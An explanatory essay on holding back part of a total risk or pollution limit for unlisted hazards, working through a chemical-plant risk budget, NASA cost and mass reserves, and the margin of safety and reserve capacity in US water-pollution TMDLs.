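# Reserves held back for unknown hazards when a total risk target is divided

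## What a reserve for unknown hazards is

A reserve for unknown hazards is the part of a total limit on risk, pollution or harm that the body setting the limit deliberately assigns to no known source. The idea comes up wherever an authority sets a total and then divides it, such as the pollution allowed in a river, the fish a fleet may catch, the carbon dioxide the world may still emit, or the chance of a fatal failure in an aircraft or a reactor. It also comes up for artificial intelligence if a government or developer limits the total harm AI systems may cause and then has to divide that limit among the known dangers.

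Suppose a regulator decides that a chemical plant may have at most 100 chances in a million, each year, of an accident that kills people outside its fence. This is the total risk target, the most risk that all sources together may cause in a stated period. One unit is one chance in a million per year. The plant's engineers know of five hazards, and the regulator gives fire 30 units, explosion 20, the release of toxic gas 15, flooding 10 and structural collapse 5. Each figure is an allocation, the share of the target assigned to one source. The allocations add up to 80, which leaves 20 units unassigned.

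In symbols, with T for the total target, a₁ to aₙ for the allocations and R for the reserve:

T = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ + R

The reserve share is R divided by T, here 20%. Adding probabilities like this is accurate enough when each accident is rare and counted under only one heading. The identity is true by definition, even when R is zero. Because T is fixed, a larger reserve leaves less of the risk target for known hazards such as fire and flooding, so the plant's owner has to pay for thicker walls or store less gas.

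### Five things that people call a margin

An engineer could explain the 20 units in any of five ways, and only one concerns hazards nobody has thought of.

The units might cover error in the estimates for known hazards. The figure for fire depends on failure rates of pumps and valves, which are uncertain because the records cover only a few years at a few plants. The true figure may be 20 units or 45, and more data will narrow the range.

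A reserve might cover underappreciated hazards, which are hazards that are on the list but whose probability or severity was set far too low. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, puts the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia in this group. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the rubber O-rings in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. They rated both dangers much too low, largely because earlier flights had gone well.

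An unknown hazard is a way of causing harm that nobody has listed when the regulator divides the target. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the pesticide DDT, which came into widespread use before scientists had considered the side effects that later made it notorious, so better data on the listed hazards would not have helped.

The regulator may instead be keeping room for growth. A growth reserve is set aside for expected future sources of a known kind, such as a second gas tank that the owner plans to build in five years. The tank will use up those units when it is built, so if the regulator was also counting on them as protection against surprises, that protection will be gone.

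Finally, the engineer may answer that the safety comes from cautious assumptions. An assessor who assumes that the wind blows towards the town during every leak will get a high figure for toxic gas. If the true risk is 5 units and the allocation is 15, there are 10 units of slack. This slack is an implicit margin, which nobody has written down and nobody can check without knowing the true risk. An explicit margin is a stated number subtracted from what may be allocated. Implicit margins can be large, but their size depends on how pessimistic the assessor was about gas, which is unrelated to how much is missing from the list.

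A single reserve can be assigned to several of these purposes on paper while being large enough for only one. A risk budget needs a check against this double counting, as cost budgets do. NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025) requires a programme that relies on money from elsewhere in its portfolio as a reserve to show that it is not committing the same funds twice.

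The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes some of these distinctions too. It separates uncertainty about the numbers in a model, uncertainty about the model itself and uncertainty about completeness. A draft of the NRC's guidance includes under completeness both phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for handling. Only the unrecognised phenomena are unknown hazards in the sense used here.

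### From a risk multiplier to a reserve share

How big the reserve has to be depends on how far the true risk exceeds the calculated one. Call that ratio the risk multiplier, k: the true total risk divided by the risk that analysts calculate from known hazards. If C is the calculated risk, the true risk is kC, and the plant meets its target only if

kC ≤ T, so that C ≤ T/k.

Known hazards may therefore use at most 1/k of the target. The rest is the reserve, and its share is

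R/T = 1 − 1/k.

| Risk multiplier k | Reserve share | Units left for the five known hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 9% | about 91 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 |
| 5 | 80% | 20 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 |

Rearranging the formula gives the largest multiplier that a given reserve can absorb, k = 1/(1 − reserve share). The 20 units in the example are enough if the true risk is at most 1.25 times the calculated risk. The larger multipliers in the table are plausible, since Benjamin and colleagues suggest values up to 10 for new systems that engineers develop under extreme time pressure.

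The reserve share can be slightly misleading. Raising the multiplier from 5 to 10 increases the share by only ten percentage points, from 80% to 90%, but halves the risk allowed for known hazards. Benjamin and colleagues instead state the margin as a ratio to the known risk, which is k − 1 for a multiplier of k, so their margin ratio of 4 is a reserve share of 80%.

The multiplier also covers more than unknown hazards. It compares the true total risk with the calculated total, so a reserve based on it allows for underappreciated hazards and any consistent error in the ordinary estimates as well.

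The formula assumes that the missing risk shrinks in proportion when engineers reduce the known risk. Suppose the calculated risk is 80 units and k is 2, so another 80 units are missing. If the missing risk shrinks in proportion, cutting the known risk to 50 units leaves 50 missing, and the plant just meets its target of 100. If the missing risk stays at 80, the same cut leaves a total of 130. Engineers would then have to cut the known risk to 20 units, and the reserve share would have to be 80% instead of the 50% the formula gives.

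Benjamin and colleagues argue for a proportional reserve because safety measures usually protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After the loss of Columbia, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also show micrometeoroid damage. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the argument fails when a fix is narrow. A sprinkler over one pump does little to reduce the risk from unlisted hazards, though better operator training might reduce it substantially. The formula is therefore most reliable where a regulator tightens allocations through general measures. It gives too small a reserve where the owner meets each allocation with a separate specialized device.

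### The category for everything else

The budget so far includes a reserve but does not specify what it contains. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) provide a way to describe its contents in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, where they define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The chemical plant's budget can use probabilities alone only because its target fixes the consequence in advance, as an accident that kills people outside the fence.

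This way of defining risk underlies probabilistic risk assessment, which lists accident scenarios, estimates the probability of each and adds them up. Kaplan and Garrick wrote partly in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of this sort for nuclear power. The critics objected that an analyst can list only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios. They were worried about the scenarios left out, so more careful analysis of the listed ones could not answer their objection.

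Kaplan and Garrick accept that any list of scenarios is incomplete, but deny that this is a reason not to build reactors, since the list for whatever a country builds instead will be incomplete too. This argument works only if the lists are about equally incomplete, and the list for a coal plant with a century of operation behind it is probably more complete than the list for a reactor of a new design. Kaplan and Garrick then amend their definition of risk. To the listed scenarios, numbered 1 to N, they add one more, s with the subscript N+1, which by definition contains every scenario not listed elsewhere and so makes the list logically complete.

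They admit that this looks like a trick, but argue that it is a little more than that because it turns a worry into a quantity that somebody has to estimate. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. An analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how often unlisted accidents might happen, and weights each possible frequency by how well it predicts what has been observed. The analyst always knows that no unlisted scenario has happened yet, because any that had happened would be on the list.

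A clean record makes very high residual risks less believable, but it hardly distinguishes a reserve that is large enough from one that is five times too small. If accidents strike at random at a rate of f per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−ft). Over 1,000 years of operation, summed across many similar plants, a residual risk of 1,000 units, ten times the plant's whole target, would produce a clean record with a probability of 37%. At 100 units, enough to use up the target by itself, the probability is 90%, and at the 20 units of the reserve it is 98%. Choosing between those last two values therefore depends mostly on the prior, which is a matter of judgment. This would be even more true for AI systems, which have a much shorter record.

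The clean record has a further weakness because analysts add each surprise to the list after it happens, which returns the residual category's count to zero. An industry that has had three surprises will therefore report that no unlisted scenario has occurred, just like an industry that has had none. The three surprises are surely evidence that a fourth may happen, but an analyst who looks only at the residual category's count will overlook them.

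Judgment has a known bias in this task. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they ran in 1978 with a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can fail, in this case a car that will not start. Some students saw the full tree, with six named branches and one for all other problems, and put 7.8% of failures under "other". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have put 46.8% under "other", but they put 14.0%. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did better, but still put only 21.5% under "other" when their colleagues' answers implied 44.1%.

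These percentages are reserve shares, so they can be converted to multipliers. The students behaved as if there were about 1.2 times as many causes as the tree listed, when the full tree implied 1.9 times as many. For the mechanics, the figures are 1.3 and 1.8. The groups were small (16 mechanics saw the shortened tree), and their estimates were compared with other people's opinions rather than a garage's repair records. Still, both novices and experts left too small a remainder. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) later tested three explanations for this error, including that missing causes do not come to mind.

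In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, nearly four decades after his paper with Kaplan, Garrick (2018) still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. But he now explained it differently, telling a conference of colleagues that analysts know how to make more complete assessments and choose not to because regulations do not require it. To the extent that this is why hazards are missing, the remedy is to list more of them, and a reserve is a poor substitute for the analysis that was skipped.

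### Why cost and mass budgets carry reserves

Even engineers who would hesitate to put a number on unlisted accidents readily set numerical reserves for money and weight. *Contingency vs. Management Reserves*, a guide to project budgets, distinguishes contingency for risks that managers have identified from a management reserve for those they have not. NASA keeps Unallocated Future Expenses, a part of the estimated cost that it assigns to no element of the work. It sets the size of this reserve using a confidence level, which is the estimated probability that a project will keep to both its budget and its schedule. The project manager's agreement should normally have a confidence level of at least 50%, and the usual standard for NASA's commitment to Congress is 70%. If a project reaches 50% at $900 million and 70% at $1 billion, NASA holds the extra $100 million at a level of management above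 the project manager. Because this kind of reserve is calculated from the estimate, it mostly protects against risks the estimators already had in mind.

Spacecraft mass is a clearer example. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) gives each component a growth allowance, because designs tend to gain weight in predictable ways. The mission as a whole holds a separate margin for "unknown unknowns", so that subsystems don't each add their own. This margin must exceed 15% of the current estimated mass at an early review, 10% at the preliminary design review and 5% at the critical design review, and it may fall to zero in the last phase before launch. For a craft with an estimated mass of 1,000 kilograms and a growth allowance of 100, a margin of 150 kilograms is 15% of the estimated mass and 12% of the 1,250 kilograms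 allowed in total.

In most places, safety probabilities have had no such reserve. Benjamin and colleagues observe that policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons encouraged probabilistic risk assessment without requiring a margin between the calculated probability and the limit. They point out that cost overruns are visible while a project is still under way. The estimate for the James Webb Space Telescope, for example, rose from $1.6 billion in 1996 to $8.8 billion in 2013. A rise in the probability of loss can't be observed in the same way, because for a system with little operating history that probability exists only as the output of a model.

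Mass is at the opposite extreme because the finished spacecraft is weighed, so Goddard can let the margin fall to zero. The chemical plant's true risk is never measured this directly. Even if it is five times the target, the plant has a 98% chance of running for 40 years without a fatal accident outside the fence, compared with 99.6% if it exactly meets the target. An owner who leaves out the reserve will therefore very probably never be found out, and paying for one brings no visible return. A project manager has a much more pressing reason to hold back some mass, because the rocket might otherwise be unable to lift its payload.

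Regulators can also deal with an incomplete list of hazards after a plant has started up. The NRC's guidance on completeness, for example, includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action to find surprises. This is sensible where the first surprise is likely to be small, but it does not determine how much of the risk budget to reserve beforehand. Leaving out a reserve amounts to setting it at zero, which is correct only if k is 1 or less, meaning that the risk from the missing hazards is no larger than the caution already built into the figures for the listed ones.

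## Water pollution: the margin of safety in US river and lake limits

US law requires a margin of safety whenever a state divides up the pollution that a damaged river or lake can take. The Clean Water Act of 1972 first limits what factories and sewage works discharge, based on what treatment technology can achieve. Where those limits leave the water unfit for its intended use, such as drinking or fishing, section 303(d) of the Act requires the state to calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL) for each pollutant responsible and submit it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, little happened under section 303(d) until environmental groups sued in more than three dozen states. By 2018 EPA's archive held more than 71,000 TMDL documents (Quinn, Kumar and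 colleagues, 2019, *Tool for Searching USEPA's TMDL Reports Repository*), so there is a long record of how officials choose the required margin.

EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, which the agency last updated in June 2026, gives the equation as

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

ΣWLA is the sum of the wasteload allocations, the shares for point sources such as sewage works. ΣLA is the sum of the load allocations, the shares for diffuse sources such as farm runoff and for the natural background. MOS is the margin of safety. The total normally equals the loading capacity, which EPA's *Guidance for Water Quality-based Decisions* (1991) defines as the most pollution a water can receive without violating its standards. The loading capacity corresponds to T in the chemical plant's budget, the allocations to a₁ through aₙ, and the margin to R. The unit here is usually a weight of pollutant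 per day or year instead of a probability.

### What the margin covers

Congress required a margin of safety to account for "any lack of knowledge concerning the relationship between effluent limitations and water quality". This wording refers to uncertainty about how a discharge affects the water. For example, a state may know that a sewage works releases 400 kilograms of phosphorus a year but be unsure how much algae will grow in the lake as a result. The statute does not mention undiscovered sources of pollution.

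The rest of the procedure assumes that the list of sources is complete. In EPA's overview, the state identifies all contributing sources and gives each a portion of the load. The overview defines diffuse sources as all sources other than point sources, so an undiscovered source, such as a field of leaking septic tanks, would formally belong to the load allocation and not to the margin. The diffuse category looks rather like the one that Kaplan and Garrick added for every unlisted scenario. But models of the kind New York has used calculate the diffuse load from the known uses of the surrounding land, so the category contains no allowance for undiscovered sources.

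State agencies read the margin's purpose somewhat more broadly than Congress wrote it. In the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Margin of safety* (2017), the margin covers uncertainty about how much each source releases. Crumpacker and Butkus (2009), in *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, note that an explicit margin can also include room for population growth or climate change. Even on these readings, the margin applies to one pollutant at a time. A chemical that nobody suspects of doing harm has no TMDL and therefore no margin.

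Still, a kilogram of phosphorus from an overlooked source has the same effect on the lake as a kilogram from a listed one. A margin meant for errors in the model can therefore also cover an overlooked source, if the errors have not already used it up. The margin is more likely to cover both when it is large compared with the errors.

### One lake, two budgets

A state can make the margin explicit or implicit. The Minnesota agency lists three explicit methods: aiming for cleaner water than the standard demands, adding a safety factor to the estimated loads, or holding back part of the capacity. The implicit methods are cautious assumptions about the target load, about the sources and how much of their pollution reaches the water, or about how well restoration will work. In 1991 EPA treated the implicit margin as normal and the explicit one as an addition for when cautious assumptions did not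 provide enough margin.

By the best available estimate, a hypothetical lake can take 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year before algae make it unfit for swimming. It now receives 1,400 kilograms: 400 from a sewage works, 800 from farms and 200 from natural background, which nobody can reduce. To create an explicit margin of safety, the state holds back 10% of the capacity, or 100 kilograms, and divides the remaining 900.

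To create an implicit margin, the state makes two cautious assumptions. It calculates the lake's capacity for a dry year, when less water flushes through, and gets 920 kilograms instead of 1,000. It also assumes that all 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus that leave the fields each year reach the lake, although the best estimate is 80%.

| Kilograms of phosphorus per year | Present load | Budget with explicit margin | Budget with implicit margin |
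|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage works | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Farms | 800 | 500 | 520 |
| Natural background | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Margin of safety | none | 100 | no number |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,000 | 920 |

The implicit budget is harder on the farms, even though it gives them 520 kilograms instead of 500. Under the explicit budget, farmers may let 625 kilograms leave their fields, because the state counts only 80% of that, or 500 kilograms, as arriving. Under the implicit budget, they must cut the losses from their fields to 520 kilograms, because the state counts every kilogram as arriving.

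The size of the implicit margin depends on how much of the farm phosphorus reaches the lake. If 80% does, 416 kilograms arrive from the farms and 816 in total, which leaves 184 kilograms of slack in an average year, or 18% of the capacity. If all of it does, the slack is 80 kilograms in an average year and zero in a dry one. An inspector couldn't tell which figure is right without knowing the fraction that reaches the lake, and the state made its cautious assumption because it didn't know that fraction.

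Implicit margins are also hard to add up. A regulator with 30 lakes can simply total 30 explicit margins, but would have to rebuild 30 models to total the implicit ones. Within a single model, the cautious assumptions may overlap. A dry year also washes less phosphorus off the fields, so the two dangers in the example seldom occur together. A list of cautious assumptions also leaves out any optimistic ones. Suppose the state has overlooked 150 kilograms of phosphorus that old lakebed mud releases each year. The explicit budget then leads to a load of 1,050 kilograms, 50 more than the lake can take in an average year. The implicit budget leads to 966 or 1,070 kilograms, depending again on the unmeasured fraction.

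Crumpacker and Butkus reviewed TMDLs from several states and found a wide range of practices behind implicit margins. They used cases on bacteria, toxic substances, excess nutrients and warm streams to show that an analyst can quantify such a margin, and recommended doing so in TMDLs. Quinn and colleagues found that implicit margins typically rest on "poorly articulated management practices". An agency can reduce the problem by recording each cautious assumption, as Minnesota advises, but readers must still work out how much protection the assumptions give.

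### The customary 10%

Explicit margins are easy to check, but most have little justification. In *Margin of Safety in TMDLs*, Nunoo and colleagues (2020) used text-mining software to review the margins in TMDLs approved between 2002 and 2016. The most common value across the states and territories was 10% of the estimated loading capacity, and 84% of the explicit margins were set without any method of estimating uncertainty. Margins were generally larger for lakes and for waters that a state protects for aquatic life. This suggests that some officials adjusted the margin to the case, but it does not show that they adjusted it by the right amount.

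The 10% seems to come partly from imitation. The Minnesota agency reports that it has traditionally set aside 10% and that federal guidance used the same value in its examples. It concedes that the figure is hard to justify scientifically unless the state has done further analysis. For other cases, it suggests saying that the margin reflects best professional judgment and leaves allocations that are reasonable and achievable. A state can fairly consider whether the allocations are achievable, but that has no bearing on how wrong the model might be.

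A margin of 10% can cover a true load up to 11% above the calculated one. It has to cover errors in the models, which the National Research Council's *Assessing the TMDL Approach to Water Quality Management* (2001) puts at about 30% to 40% for simple models that predict the average phosphorus or nitrogen in a lake from the measured load. The error is probably larger where the load is itself an estimate. The report also gives errors for a more detailed model of Lake Ontario, which ranged from 8% for nitrate to 390% for ammonia, with half between 44% and 91%.

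The chance that the imaginary lake breaks its standard can be roughly calculated by treating the 30% to 40% as one standard deviation of a bell curve and assuming that the phosphorus concentration rises in proportion to the load. With no margin, the chance is 50% even if every source keeps to its allocation. With a margin of 10%, it is still between 36% and 39%. To bring it down to 5%, the state would have to hold back between 33% and 40% of the capacity. These figures are probably too high for a well-studied lake, because a model fitted to that lake should do better than these general ones, but they may be too low for a poorly studied one.

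On these numbers, errors in the model can be several times larger than the usual margin, even before counting any overlooked source. The National Research Council called the typical margin "an arbitrarily selected numeric safety factor" and urged EPA to require an uncertainty analysis instead. It argued partly on financial grounds. Although too small a margin leaves the water polluted, too large a margin makes cities and farms pay for controls they don't need, so a better model that justifies a smaller margin could save a lot of money. The Council also criticized EPA for recommending formal uncertainty analysis while favouring elaborate models for which nobody had done a thorough one.

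### Margins calculated from the model's errors

Engineers have since published several ways to calculate the margin. All of them depend on how sure the public wants to be that the water will meet its standard, a choice that can't be made on scientific grounds. Dilks and Freedman (2004), in *Improved Consideration of the Margin of Safety in Total Maximum Daily Load Development*, put that choice first. Officials choose a level of protection, and the analyst then selects an explicit or implicit method, calculates the margin needed to provide that protection, and checks whether the resulting plan is feasible.

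Walker (2003), in *Consideration of Variability and Uncertainty in Phosphorus Total Maximum Daily Loads*, did this for lakes by adding random terms to the equation that balances phosphorus entering a lake against phosphorus leaving it. Some terms represent variation from year to year, and others represent gaps in knowledge. Officials choose how often the lake must meet its goal and how confident they want to be that it will, and the equation gives the margin. Walker warned that the margin could be large. It should also grow with the required cut in phosphorus, because a forecast of a deep cut depends more on untested assumptions about how well the control measures will work.

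Zhang and Yu (2004), in *Applying the First-Order Error Analysis in Determining the Margin of Safety*, wanted to replace the subjective 5% to 10% with a method that takes little computing. If a model's output y depends on independent inputs x₁ to xₙ, then approximately

Var(y) = Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² Var(xᵢ)

The analyst multiplies the variance of each input by the square of how strongly the output responds to that input, then adds up the results. Because of the squares, the largest contribution dominates. Errors of 25% and 5% from two inputs, for example, combine to about 25.5%. Zhang and Yu applied the method to nitrate in Muddy Creek and Dry River in Virginia, where rainfall was by far the largest source of uncertainty. They concluded that the right margin differs between regions with different rainfall and rises as a plan relies more on cuts from diffuse sources, neither of which a uniform 10%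 margin can reflect.

Langseth and Brown's *Risk-Based Margins of Safety for Phosphorus TMDLs in Lakes* (2010) borrows from structural engineering, where the safety margin is the gap between the load a structure should be able to bear and the load it is expected to carry. Designers make the gap wide enough to keep the risk of failure acceptable over the structure's life. The margins Langseth and Brown calculated this way for lakes in Massachusetts differed widely from those the state had adopted. Hantush's *Estimation of TMDLs and Margin of Safety under Conditions of Uncertainty* (2009) calculates how the margin grows with the degree of protection, but only for a hypothetical lake.

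These methods would bring the margin closer to what Congress asked for, but they would not make it a reserve for unknown sources. An error analysis varies quantities already in the model, such as rainfall, so it would not account for a source the model omits, such as the lakebed.

Measurement helps more, because an inspector can sample the water and measure its phosphorus. If the listed sources account for 1,400 kilograms a year and the measurements imply 1,550, something is missing from the list. The check is imperfect, since an analyst who trusts the list may make the model fit by raising the estimate for farms. The total will then be right, but phosphorus from the lakebed will be attributed to farms. Still, a large unlisted source of a known pollutant is unlikely to go unnoticed for long in a river or lake that someone samples regularly. This may be one reason the TMDL programme has managed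 without a separate reserve for such sources.

The main objection to calculated margins is practical. Dilks and Freedman say that few analysts have experience in measuring the uncertainty, no policy sets how much protection the margin should give, and poor data can lead to margins too large to implement. The Minnesota agency stresses this last problem, arguing that if the margin reflects the true uncertainty, the waters officials know least about will face the strictest controls, whereas people expect costly controls to be based on sound evidence. In the imaginary lake, a margin of 40% would force the sewage works and the farms to cut their combined load by two thirds, rather than the 42% required under the usual margin.

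The objection identifies a real cost, but a 10% margin only shifts it from the polluters to the people who use the lake, who bear it as risk without being told. The phased approach that EPA has recommended since 1991 is more defensible. The state sets a provisional TMDL, begins the cuts, monitors the water and revises the figures. Walker expected the margin to shrink as data accumulated. A small margin at the start is reasonable only if somebody does that monitoring and revision.

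### How the courts have treated arbitrary margins

The leading ruling is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Muszynski* (2001), from the federal appeals court in New York. The case concerned phosphorus in reservoirs that supply New York City's drinking water. The state had estimated the most phosphorus each reservoir could take without excessive growth of algae, and typically set the TMDL at 90% of that. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that no scientific or mathematical basis favoured a 10% margin over any other.

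EPA replied that no standard for choosing a margin existed, that it had used its best professional judgment, and that the model matched the measurements closely enough to make a larger margin unnecessary. The match was closer than for many models, but New York had accepted results when the predicted phosphorus came within 20% of the measured phosphorus, a tolerance twice the size of the 10% margin. New York had also explained that the margin was there to cover year-to-year variation in water flow and in the reservoirs' response, so none of it was deliberately set aside for unknown hazards.

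The judges upheld the margin. They admitted it involved "an uncomfortable degree of discretion", but reasoned that if EPA had to prove one number better than all others, it would be unable to act against a clear danger whose size it could not measure. They also noted that the TMDLs were a first phase, which the state would revise as data came in. On a separate challenge by NRDC, the court sent the case back for EPA to explain why New York had expressed the limits per year when phosphorus varies with the seasons. In 2011 a federal district court in Washington, D.C., quoted the passage on discretion in another water pollution case, *Anacostia Riverkeeper v. Jackson*.

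The judges wrote that NRDC's argument would have had more force if EPA had ignored a reliable and widely used scientific method for setting the margin. Future challengers could cite the methods for calculating it from the following decade, but Nunoo and colleagues found that 84% of explicit margins use no such method, so it is hard to call any of them widely used. As long as that remains true, an agency can defend an arbitrary margin on the grounds that few agencies calculate theirs.

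The same case showed that a margin of this kind, which protects against missing the target, does not help if the target itself is wrong. New York had aimed for 20 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, a value it derived from surveys asking lake users about algae and recreation. The state conceded that drinking water might need a stricter limit, but the court accepted the value because EPA recommended no more than 25 micrograms to prevent excessive algae. If the right figure for drinking water were 15, a reservoir held 10% below the limit, at 18 micrograms, would comply with its TMDL and still be too polluted to drink from safely.

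### Whether the waters recovered

The best test of a margin would be to count how many waters met their standards when every source kept to its allocation. Few such waters were available when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked into the subject. For *Clean Water Act* (2013), GAO surveyed the state officials responsible for a representative sample of 191 TMDLs more than five years old, and received 177 responses. The officials reported that pollution had fallen in many waters but that few had fully met their standards. They said 83% of the TMDLs had achieved their targets for point sources, but only 20% had achieved their targets for diffuse sources.

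The gap arises because sewage works and factories need federal permits, which must keep them within their allocations, while the Clean Water Act relies mainly on voluntary measures for farms and other diffuse sources. If the farmers around the imaginary lake made no cuts, they would exceed their share by 300 kilograms a year, three times the explicit margin. We therefore cannot judge from the survey whether a 10% margin is enough to cover errors in the models, because in most of these waters the missed cuts probably mattered more than any error in the calculation.

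Many states had the modest margin of safety that the phased approach permits, but no assurance of the later corrections that were supposed to make it safe. Experts whom GAO asked to review 25 of the TMDLs found that 15 lacked features to help ensure that the state would revise them if necessary. These figures date from 2013, and practice may have improved since.

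## Room for future sources: growth reserves mistaken for safety margins

A state can also lose its margin of safety by allocating it to a new source. In the imaginary lake's explicit budget, the margin is 100 of the 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year. Suppose a dairy company applies to build a cheese factory that will discharge 100 kilograms a year. The company has run identical factories for decades and will sample the outflow every week, so the figure is hardly in doubt. The state grants the permit and takes the 100 kilograms from the margin.

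| Kilograms of phosphorus per year | Original budget | Budget with the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage works | 200 | 200 |
| Farms | 500 | 500 |
| Natural background | 200 | 200 |
| Cheese factory | none | 100 |
| Margin of safety | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The new budget still balances, but the state has reduced its safety margin without learning anything about the lake that would justify doing so. Suppose that leaking septic tanks, which nobody has listed, add 80 kilograms a year. The lake would have received 980 kilograms without the factory, which is within its capacity, but with the factory it receives 1,080, which exceeds it.

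The permit would be unobjectionable if the state had kept a separate 100 kilograms for growth. An applicant can draw on a growth reserve by showing how much it plans to discharge, but a margin for ignorance should shrink only when someone learns more about the lake or its sources of pollution. If the state finds the septic tanks, it can move 80 kilograms from the margin to a new allocation for them. If years of monitoring show that its model of the lake is accurate, it can reasonably release part of the margin to the factory.

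### Reserve capacity in state water plans

State agencies call the room they keep for growth "reserve capacity". Oregon's administrative rule *Establishing Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* makes reserve capacity and the margin of safety separate elements of every TMDL. The margin of safety accounts for uncertainty, and the state must explain how it derived the margin. Reserve capacity is an allocation for future growth and new or expanded sources, and the state may set it at zero if it explains why.

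Minnesota also lists them separately. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Lake Pepin Watershed Phosphorus TMDLs* includes a stretch of the Mississippi that ends at a waterfall in Minneapolis. From June to September it may carry 2,490 kilograms of phosphorus a day:

2,490 = 223 + 594 + 125 + 6 + 1,542

Point sources get 223 kilograms of phosphorus and diffuse sources 594. The margin of safety is 125, the reserve capacity is 6, and the other 1,542 arrive from upstream waters that already meet the standard. The margin is 5% of the capacity and the growth reserve about 0.2%. On the next stretch downstream, the margin is again 5%, but the growth reserve is 1.7%. Little of the phosphorus held back is therefore available to new sources.

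According to the agency's guidebook *Reviewing total maximum daily load reports* (2020), Minnesota had used reserve capacity only in phosphorus TMDLs for lakes, and only for existing communities without sewers, not for new factories or larger sewage works. When a city spreads into farmland, the agency moves part of the diffuse sources' load to the city's stormwater allocation. The growth is then covered by a known source's share, which leaves the safety margin intact.

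Wisconsin, on the opposite shore of Lake Pepin, is more generous with its reserve. EPA's *Decision Document for the Lake Pepin (Wisconsin) TMDLs* (2026) describes a reserve of 196 kilograms a year, which Minnesota's agency had calculated as 5% of the load from sewage works on the Wisconsin side. Wisconsin may give it to new or expanding factories and sewage works, or to a large livestock farm that starts discharging from a manure treatment system. Applicants don't have to show that understanding of the lake has improved, which is appropriate for a reserve meant for growth.

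A state may give the reserve and the safety margin separate names without calculating them separately. In an early draft for streams in the Willamette basin, the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality divided the 0.30°C by which human activity may warm the water. On two rivers and three creeks, factories and sewage works got 0.20°C and the reserve capacity was 0.03°C. On all other waters, they got 0.10°C and the reserve was 0.13°C. The remaining allocations were identical, so the extra 0.10°C for factories and sewage works came out of the reserve, which was 10% of the total in the first case and 43% in the second. Neither table had a line for the margin of safety. A reader who mistook the reserve for one would conclude that the state had allowed about four times as much for unknown hazards on some streams as on others, but the reserves differed because existing factories and sewage works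 needed a larger share on some streams.

Crumpacker and Butkus, in *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, would allow a TMDL to combine the growth reserve and the margin of safety in one line. This works if the TMDL states how much of the margin is for growth. Otherwise, a lake's TMDL may still list a 10% margin after the expected new houses have used up 6%, leaving only 4% for uncertainty.

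EPA's 2021 temperature TMDL for the Columbia and lower Snake rivers includes one reserve explicitly meant for both growth and gaps in EPA's knowledge. EPA gave factories, sewage works and other point sources a combined allowance of 0.1°C of warming. Existing point sources used about 0.08°C of that at the most affected spot, and EPA kept the rest for growth, new dischargers, corrections where its data on a discharge proved unrepresentative, and diffuse sources along the two rivers that it had not considered. An applicant can claim room for growth or a new discharge at any time, but the last two uses depend on somebody discovering a mistake or an omission.

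Merz, Loboy and Fricke (2025), in *Accessing and Tracking Reserve Capacity and WLAs*, explain how permit writers can draw on this reserve. A facility qualifies if there is new information about its discharge, if it expects to grow before its permit expires, or if it is new and has no allocation. EPA and the two state agencies must jointly review any request for more than 10% of the reserve remaining in a stretch of river. Smaller requests need no further action, although any of the agencies may ask for a discussion. Seven successive requests of just under 10% could therefore use up half of a stretch's reserve without a joint review. The procedure gives corrections no priority over growth. It also has no step for an overlooked diffuse source, which has no permit and so no permit writer to request a share for it.

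So far this has done no harm. By August 2025 only a seafood plant and a small sewage works had drawn on the reserve, and each had taken less than 0.2% of the summer amount in its stretch of river. An unused growth reserve protects a river from surprises as well as a safety margin of the same size. But that protection lasts only while demand stays low, and it would be weakest after rapid growth.

### Why drinking water never gets the whole safe dose

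A person may take in the same chemical from tap water, food and air. For chemicals that are harmless below some threshold, EPA wants the total to stay under a reference dose, the daily amount that a person can probably take in for a lifetime without harm. It multiplies this dose by the relative source contribution, the share of the dose that water may supply. Howd, Brown and Fan (2004), in *Risk Assessment for Chemicals in Drinking Water*, give the basic formula for drinking water:

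limit = reference dose × body weight × relative source contribution ÷ litres drunk per day

EPA uses a similar calculation for rivers and lakes, adding the fish that people eat. EPA (2026) still lists the relative source contribution as required information. For cancer-causing chemicals with no safe threshold, EPA instead limits the extra risk from water alone, so there is no total dose to divide and no reserve to hold back.

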